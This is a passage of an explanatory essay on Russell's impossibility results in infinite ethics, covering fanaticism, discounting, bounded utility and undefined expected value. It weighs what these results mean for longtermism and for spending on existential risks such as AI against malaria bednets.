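The third problem begins with another choice between two options. The first is a certain utopia that lasts a trillion trillion years, after which there is nobody. The second will almost certainly bring a trillion trillion years of mediocrity and despair, but has a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of bringing a utopia that lasts forever. Russell takes a principle from Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century mathematician who argued for betting on God: any increase in the chance of an infinite good, however small, is better than any finite gain. By this principle, the second option is better, and it would still be better if the certain utopia lasted far longer and the chance of the endless one were far smaller.

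Russell leaves his proof out of the spoken lecture, but a simple argument shows why impartiality makes the principle hard to deny. Suppose an endless series of people will live whatever we do, and we can help ten of them for certain. We could instead hold a lottery with a thousand tickets, each for a different group of ten, which gives each of 10,000 people a one-in-a-thousand chance of being helped. Exactly ten people get help whichever ticket wins, so if everyone counts equally, the lottery is as good as helping ten for certain.

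Under new rules, the first ticket helps everyone who will ever live and the other 999 help nobody. Those 10,000 people have the same chance of being helped as before, and infinitely many others gain one. By a slightly stronger form of the Pareto principle, which requires only that some people's prospects improve and nobody's get worse, the new lottery is better than helping ten people for certain. The same reasoning works for any finite number of people and any odds.

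Giving up the Pareto principle blocks this argument, but Russell doesn't think it solves the problem. He calls the extra premises of his proof "very, very modest", and he considers an impartial view that lacks the Pareto principle but still accepts Pascal's.

Greaves and MacAskill once described short-run effects as tie-breakers. If Pascal's principle is true, everything that happens over the next billion years, or any other finite period, is a tie-breaker too. A longtermist may hold that the value of malaria bednets depends mainly on their effect on economic growth and population over many centuries. For a Pascalian, it depends on whether the nets change the chance of saving immortal souls or creating pocket universes. Nobody knows how to estimate that, and an exact tie is unlikely because the slightest evidence would break it.

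A standard objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible routes to an infinite good and no sensible way to compare them. Russell is convinced that coherent comparisons are possible, and Ord offers a way to make them using the hyperreals, a number system that contains many different infinite numbers. On Ord's theory, an endless future with twice the welfare in every year is worth exactly twice as much, and a one-in-a-million chance of an endless future is worth a millionth as much as the future itself. The theory doesn't supply the probabilities, and Ord acknowledges that it keeps the Pascalian ranking. His best guess is that the answer lies in limits on how much morality can demand, so that people are sometimes permitted to choose the worse option.

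### What each response gives up

Russell compares four views in the spirit of utilitarianism. The fourth is his own work in progress, and Wilkinson has been developing a very similar view.

| View | Impartiality | Dominance | Pareto principle | Separability | Rejects Pascal's principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard utilitarianism, for finite cases only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No verdict |
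| Discounting distant people | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Impartial, without dominance | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Impartial, with dominance | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

In *Infinite aggregation*, Wilkinson (2020) argues that a theory of infinite worlds must give up one kind of Pareto principle even before risk is considered. In his view, it cannot hold both that a world is better if every region of space and time contains more value and that a world is better if every person has more. He chooses regions because he finds that the person-based view leaves many realistic options incomparable. Someone who already ranks worlds by region has less reason to insist that lowering everyone's risk is always an improvement, which makes the last row of the table less surprising.

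Discounting gives up only impartiality. Russell doesn't infer that discounting is correct, but since every view for infinite cases gives up something, he thinks it is unclear whether impartiality is the wrong principle to give up. We can't settle the matter by counting the principles each view gives up, because impartiality may matter more than several of the others together.

Ord thinks it would be "rash" to adopt discounting or bounded utility out of fear that infinite cases are otherwise unmanageable. That is a good reply to economists who discount just to keep their totals finite, but it doesn't answer Russell's first problem. In that problem, only finitely many people suffer in every possible outcome, so the totals are already finite, and the principles still conflict.

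A more drastic response is to reject the question. Perhaps options are better or worse only from somebody's point of view, or perhaps infinity is impossible. Russell has some sympathy with such replies, though he remarks that it would be striking to establish the second, a claim about physics, from the armchair. The philosopher Jacob Nebel reaches a conclusion close to the first in *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026). He argues that a rational person who wants only what is best for each of infinitely many people must care about some of them more than others. He concludes that if overall value has to be built up from what is good for individuals, it must ultimately be relative to the person judging.

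### A very small discount rate

The philosopher Frank Ramsey called discounting future welfare "ethically indefensible", and Derek Parfit called it "outrageous". Parfit argued that future harms will be no less real when they come. He asked readers to imagine learning, just after turning 21, that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. Even a modest discount rate applied over two thousand years could make her dessert count for more than the reader's death.

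Some philosophers defend favouring people nearer in time on the basis of what each person owes to others. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, appeals to bonds of partiality that weaken over the generations, and Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, argues that nearness in time strengthens duties such as the duty to save. Russell's proposal is more radical because it concerns which outcomes are better overall.

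He suggests two ways to soften it. First, the rate could be tiny, such as 0.0000001% (one in a billion) a year. Over two thousand years that reduces the weight of a death by only 0.0002%, so Cleopatra should go without. Second, the correct rate could be vague, with many candidates, none definitely wrong. It would then sometimes be indeterminate which of two options is better, though not in Cleopatra's case. The candidates could even be symmetrical, some giving more weight to people now and others to people in the far future, which would make the view less self-regarding.

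The effect of a minute rate is easy to calculate. If every year of an endless future is equally good and the annual rate is *r*, the whole future is worth

1 + (1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + … = 1/*r*

present years. At 1%, that is only 100 years. At one in a billion, it is a billion. With 100 million births a year, a billion years means 10¹⁷ lives, which falls between Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ and their low estimate of 10¹⁸. The total is finite only if the population doesn't keep growing faster than the discount rate.

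Even a rate this low is enough to reject Pascal's principle. An endless utopia would be worth a billion present years, so a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of it would be worth about 30 nanoseconds. The guaranteed utopia of a trillion trillion years would be worth almost exactly as much as the endless one, and far more than the gamble.

A lower discount rate only postpones the unfairness, however. Hong and Russell point out that on any such view, the smallest benefit to one person outweighs the greatest benefits to some infinite group. At a rate of one in a billion per year, everything that happens more than about 21 billion years from now counts, in total, for less than one present year. This is the same kind of result as in Parfit's example, though less shocking.

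Longtermism can hold under this much discounting. At a rate of one in a billion, everything after the first century makes up 99.99999% of the value of an endless constant future. At 1%, it makes up only 37%, which fits the warning of Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an infinite world*, that exponential discounting can leave much less support for longtermism. Russell accepts that a tiny rate would lead to similar conclusions about the far future, but says the arguments for them would need different foundations. Any rate that keeps the total finite avoids his three problems, so a longtermist who gave up impartiality would need a separate argument that the rate is closer to one in a billion than to 1%.

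## What follows for reducing existential risk, including risk from AI

Russell makes one direct remark about AI, in his 2023 paper. He notes that money that could prevent thousands of cases of malaria might instead very slightly reduce the risk of extreme catastrophes from climate change, artificial intelligence or pandemics. He finds this predicament "puzzling and troubling" and doesn't say which use of the money is better.

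Russell's theorems alone can't settle the matter, partly because fanaticism is a claim about every probability, however small, while a decision about AI involves a particular one. Someone who rejects fanaticism can still be willing to give up a lot for a one-in-100,000 chance of saving humanity. A fanatic can also refuse a particular gamble with a tiny chance of success, because the payoff needed to justify it might be larger than any the future could provide.

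### How small the chances are

The total probability of a catastrophe is different from the amount by which a donation or a policy changes it. Shulman and Thornley give figures for both in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*. For the total, they use Ord's 2020 estimate of a 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe over the next century, which is close to their own view. For the change, they consider a ten-year package of US government spending on AI, pandemics and nuclear war, costing less than $400 billion. They expect it to cut the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points that decade, and think 0.5 is a better estimate.

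These figures rest largely on judgment, since no such catastrophe has happened. If the effect were proportional to spending, a $10,000 donation would lower the chance of catastrophe by between one in 40 billion and one in 8 billion. So even if the risk is 10%, each donor's effect on it may be tiny.

At $4,000 a life, $1 billion spent on malaria bednets saves 250,000 people. For $1 billion spent on reducing extinction risk to do at least as much good, the number of present and future people at stake must be at least 250,000 divided by the resulting drop in the probability of extinction.

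| Source of the estimate | Drop in risk per $1 billion | People needed to match bednets |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley, better estimate | 1 in 80,000 | 20 billion |
| Greaves and MacAskill, AI safety | 1 in 100,000 | 25 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, minimum | 1 in 400,000 | 100 billion |
| Greaves and MacAskill, case where bednets win | 1 in 10 billion | 2.5 quadrillion |

The rows for Shulman and Thornley treat every catastrophe as an extinction, which makes the package look better than it is. Even so, the first three rows don't depend on a vast future. At 100 million births a year, the 8 billion people alive today plus everyone born in the next two centuries would come to more than 25 billion. Accepting a one-in-100,000 chance of saving 25 billion people doesn't require fanaticism.

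Unlike the others, the last row combines a one-in-10-billion chance of success with a population that humanity would probably reach only by lasting for millions of years or settling space. The case for reducing existential risk starts to depend on something like fanaticism when the effect on the risk is this small, or when most of the benefit comes from very unlikely futures. But if much of the benefit in the first three rows comes within two centuries, those rows support reducing the risk without showing that the far future matters most.

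### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. If a catastrophe kills at least 5 billion of 9 billion people, cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies already assign a dollar value to small reductions in the risk of death. At the Department of Transportation's lowest figure of $7 million per life, the benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this at 7% a year for ten years, as if all the benefit came at the end of the decade, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today, which is more than the package of preventive measures costs.

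This argument doesn't depend on fanaticism or impartiality, because the chance of success is one in a thousand, the benefits are finite, and the calculation leaves out foreigners. Russell's results therefore give no reason to doubt it.

It supports less than many longtermists want, though. A government can fund everything that is worth more than it costs, but a donor with a fixed budget wants the best option. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save 5 million present lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. A cut of 0.5 points would lower the price to $16,000 per life, still four times that of bednets. Parts of the package could do better than the whole. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and counting only present lives, they would be as cost-effective as bednets if they lowered the risk by 0.05 points. Whether they would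 is a question about AI policy, and we can't use decision theory to answer it.

Shulman and Thornley nevertheless think longtermists should campaign for this policy rather than a strongly longtermist one. They expect it to reduce existential risk by almost as much. A strongly longtermist government would in principle impose extreme burdens on its citizens for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They think governments should fund measures that mainly help later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilization, but only as much as present citizens are willing to pay.

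### Putting a ceiling on utility

Bounded utility looks like an obvious way to stop tiny chances of vast futures from dominating a decision. An illustration with invented numbers shows that it may not. Suppose the utility of a universe with *n* happy lives is

u(n) = n / (n + 10¹⁰)

Utility here rises from 0 towards a ceiling of 1, reaching 0.5 at 10 billion lives. One option adds 1,000 lives for certain, and the other has a 3 in 100 million chance of adding 10¹⁶ lives. The gamble adds more lives in expectation, 300 million against 1,000. The table gives the expected gain in utility.

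| Other people who ever live | 1,000 lives for certain | Gamble on 10¹⁶ lives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10¹¹ people in the past | 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

If no one else ever lives, the bound limits the gamble's value enough to make the sure option better. But if 100 billion people have already lived, roughly the number born so far, the gamble is more than three times as good as the sure option. Those past lives already put utility at about 0.91, where the curve is nearly flat, so another thousand lives add very little, while the vast future would still raise utility almost to 1. Reducing existential risk can therefore remain a priority even if utility is bounded.

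The ranking in this example changes when the number of past people passes about 23 billion. Someone deciding whether to take the gamble would have to find out how many people lived in antiquity, or in other galaxies, even though the choice affects none of them. This violates Background Independence. A separate ceiling for each region or period avoids this but violates Compensation, and the sure option is then better whatever happened in the past.

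In real choices, humanity has some middling chance of survival with or without a given donation, and the donation changes that chance only slightly. This also weakens the effect of a bound. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that bounded utility need not be less fanatical than expected value in such cases. In the illustration, suppose 10¹¹ people have already lived and the vast future has a 50% chance. An extra thousand lives would add practically nothing in the half of cases where that future comes about, so the sure option's gain falls to 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Raising the chance of the vast future by 3 in 100 million is still worth 2.7 × 10⁻⁹.

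Tarsney distinguishes rejecting fanaticism from accepting what he calls anti-fanaticism, the view that rationality requires preferring some sure good to any prize, however great, if the prize's probability is small enough. He extends this requirement to small shifts in probability and proves that the extended requirement contradicts three plausible principles: preferences never run in a circle, a minimal dominance principle holds, and for every outcome there is a better one and a worse one.

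Suppose someone would always rather save a thousand more people for certain than raise the chance of a flourishing future by one in a million, however good that future is. They start with a flourishing future of 10¹⁶ people that is certain to happen, and are offered a million trades. Each trade saves a thousand people for certain but shifts a one-in-a-million chance from that future to early extinction. They prefer to accept every trade, but by the end they have saved a billion people and made early extinction certain, which is plainly worse than what they started with.

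Anyone who wants to avoid that must refuse at least one trade, and so must sometimes accept a definite loss for a tiny increase in the chance of a good future. This does not prove fanaticism. To derive even a weak version, Tarsney must assume that preferences are transitive and that a person can rank any two options, which he considers much more contentious. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should drop the assumption that they can rank any two options. They may then have no preference between a sure good and a long shot, so working on existential risk would be permissible but not required.

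### Ranking by stochastic dominance alone

Tarsney's earlier proposal to rank prospects by stochastic dominance alone leaves many options unranked in this way. On their own, the thousand certain lives and the gamble on 10¹⁶ are incomparable, because the sure option is more likely to produce at least a thousand lives and the gamble is more likely to produce at least a million.

Uncertainty about the rest of the universe can settle the choice between a long shot and a sure good. Tarsney proved the result behind Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument, that any long shot can stochastically dominate a sure good if the prize and the background uncertainty are big enough. Russell's version of the proof lets us calculate how much uncertainty is enough. Suppose the unaffected part of the universe has some most likely total value, positive or negative, and the probability of other totals halves with every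 70 billion lives' worth of value in either direction. Then the 3-in-100-million gamble raises the chance of reaching any given total by more than the thousand certain lives do, so we can conclude that the gamble is better without using a utility function.

The same proof requires wider uncertainty when the chance is smaller. For odds of one in a trillion trillion, it requires probabilities that halve only every 2 × 10²⁷ lives. Under this theory, someone who is very uncertain about the universe can therefore accept fairly long shots while leaving the most extreme ones unranked.

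Russell calls the theory's rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted", because it leaves extreme gambles unranked against safe options instead of ranking them lower. Under the theory, whether work on AI risk beats a sure good on Earth can also depend on how uncertain we are about distant galaxies. This dependence makes the theory useful to longtermists, because it lets people who reject both fanaticism and a ceiling on value reach some of the verdicts of expected value, provided their uncertainty is wide enough.

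### A future with no expected value

Longtermists who keep expected value with no ceiling have a different problem. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the future may have no expected value at all, not even an infinite one. His simplest example is the Pasadena game, a variant of the St. Petersburg gamble that includes losses. Heads on the first flip brings a gain of 2, on the second a loss of 2, on the third a gain of 8/3, on the fourth a loss of 4, and so on. Weighting each result by its probability gives

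1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

Added in this order, the terms sum to about 0.69. But the gains alone add up to infinity, as do the losses, so a different order can produce any total.

Real decisions about humanity's future are unlikely to take the form of the Pasadena game, so Wilkinson also offers a model of the distant future. In this model, life spreads into clusters that the expansion of the universe eventually separates permanently, so a disaster in one can't reach the others. Each cluster is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out. The total value is the combined number of years the clusters last, multiplied by the average value of a year, which might be positive or negative. Enormous totals are improbable, but their probabilities shrink too slowly for the expected value to converge.

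The obvious objections are that growth may have to stop, or that some exotic physical event might wipe out life everywhere at once. Wilkinson replies that the model only has to have some chance of being right, because if one possible model gives an undefined expectation, the overall expectation is undefined too.

If Russell is correct, expected value theory does not imply that reducing extinction risk is an improvement, that saving a child today is an improvement, or that two breakfast cereals with identical effects on the future are equally good. The usual argument for longtermism then fails, along with every other argument that ranks options by expected total value.

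A utility function that flattens out for extremely good and extremely bad outcomes would restore the comparisons, but Wilkinson wants to remain risk-neutral, so he extends expected value instead. He orders each option's possible outcomes from worst to best and, at each percentile, subtracts the second option's value from the first's. He then adds up the differences, leaving out the same small fraction at each end. The first option is better if the sum approaches a positive number or grows without limit as that fraction shrinks to zero.

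On this theory, saving the child is an improvement and the two cereals are equally good. Reducing extinction risk is better if the far future is more likely to be good than bad, as Wilkinson thinks it is. In that case, even the smallest increase in the probability of survival is better than any finite benefit to people alive now. He calls this "perhaps surprising and counterintuitive" and treats it as only suggestive, because his theory might also fail under a more complicated model of the future.

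The rescued case for longtermism is fanatical in practice. It also depends entirely on whether the far future leans towards good or bad. If the future leans even slightly towards bad, the same reasoning makes reducing extinction risk worse than any finite loss today. The theory also gives up Independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same chance of a third never changes which is better. This is a standard axiom of expected value theory, so giving it up adds to the list of general principles that Russell says the unbounded view must abandon or restrict.

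### What critics have to add

The theorems show only that certain principles can't all be true, so any argument from them against longtermism needs a further premise about which principle to reject. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum have used Lin's losses to argue that maximizing expected total welfare is irrational. Their argument requires that real prospects could have an infinite expectation. Giving any positive probability to such a prospect is enough, unless equally extreme losses offset it. The argument also requires that losing money in stories like Lin's is irrational even when infinitely many outcomes are possible, and Russell and Isaacs are unsure about that.

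Forum critics also argue that utilitarianism undermines itself, because principles that support it in finite cases, such as Separability and the Pareto principle, contradict it in infinite ones. The argument needs a further premise, that anyone who accepts a principle for finitely many possibilities must accept it for infinitely many. Russell is sympathetic, and suspects that the need for restrictions may reveal "something wrong about the underlying ideas", but he describes utilitarianism with expected value as "a consistent live option". Even if the critics are right about utilitarianism, longtermism could survive with a ceiling on utility or a very small discount rate.

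Other philosophers cite Russell to answer him. In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk imagines a rescue boat that can either reach an island with one person for certain or try to reach an island with four people, with a 1/3 chance of success. If no one knows which of the five people is on which island, trying to reach the four gives each person a 4/15 chance of rescue instead of 3/15. That seems better, and knowing who is on which island shouldn't change the answer. The same reasoning favors the riskier rescue however low its chance of success, as long as enough people could be saved.

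Kowalczyk concedes that his premises contradict one another when there are infinitely many possible people, much as Russell's do. He suggests that "better" has no determinate meaning in those cases. He compares this to asking whether there are fewer square numbers than whole numbers. It is sensible to answer yes, because the squares are only some of the whole numbers, but also sensible to answer no, because each whole number has its own square. If every reasonable way of extending "better" to infinite cases preserves fanaticism, we don't need to choose among them.

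This reply defends only part of the longtermist case, because it applies to people who will die unless someone rescues them, whereas most of the expected benefit of preventing extinction goes to people who would otherwise never exist. Kowalczyk also thinks it is reasonable to be wary of particular long shots. If an expert puts the chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives at one in 80 quadrillion, with a margin of error of one in 100 quadrillion, the expected number saved could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25. Even Shulman and Thornley's two estimates for their own package differ by a factor of five.

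David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and a prominent critic of longtermism, told Pierson and Gibert in *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of a bioethics podcast, that existential risk isn't very high and that the work on it isn't particularly effective. He also doubts the "time of perils" hypothesis that risk will fall by many orders of magnitude and stay low if humanity gets through the present period. The episode's reading list includes nothing by Russell.

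His doubt about the hypothesis matters because a vast future requires a very low risk of extinction. If the risk stayed at 10% a century, humanity could expect to last about ten more centuries. At 100 million births a year, that would mean around 100 billion future people. This is enough to justify AI safety work if $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000, as Greaves and MacAskill assume. If $1 billion lowers the risk by only one in 10 billion, it is far short of the 2.5 quadrillion people needed. A longtermist can reply that the risk has at least a small chance of falling almost to zero, and that the resulting future would be large enough to dominate the calculation. That reply relies on a small probability of an enormous good, which is the kind of reasoning that Russell's results call into question.
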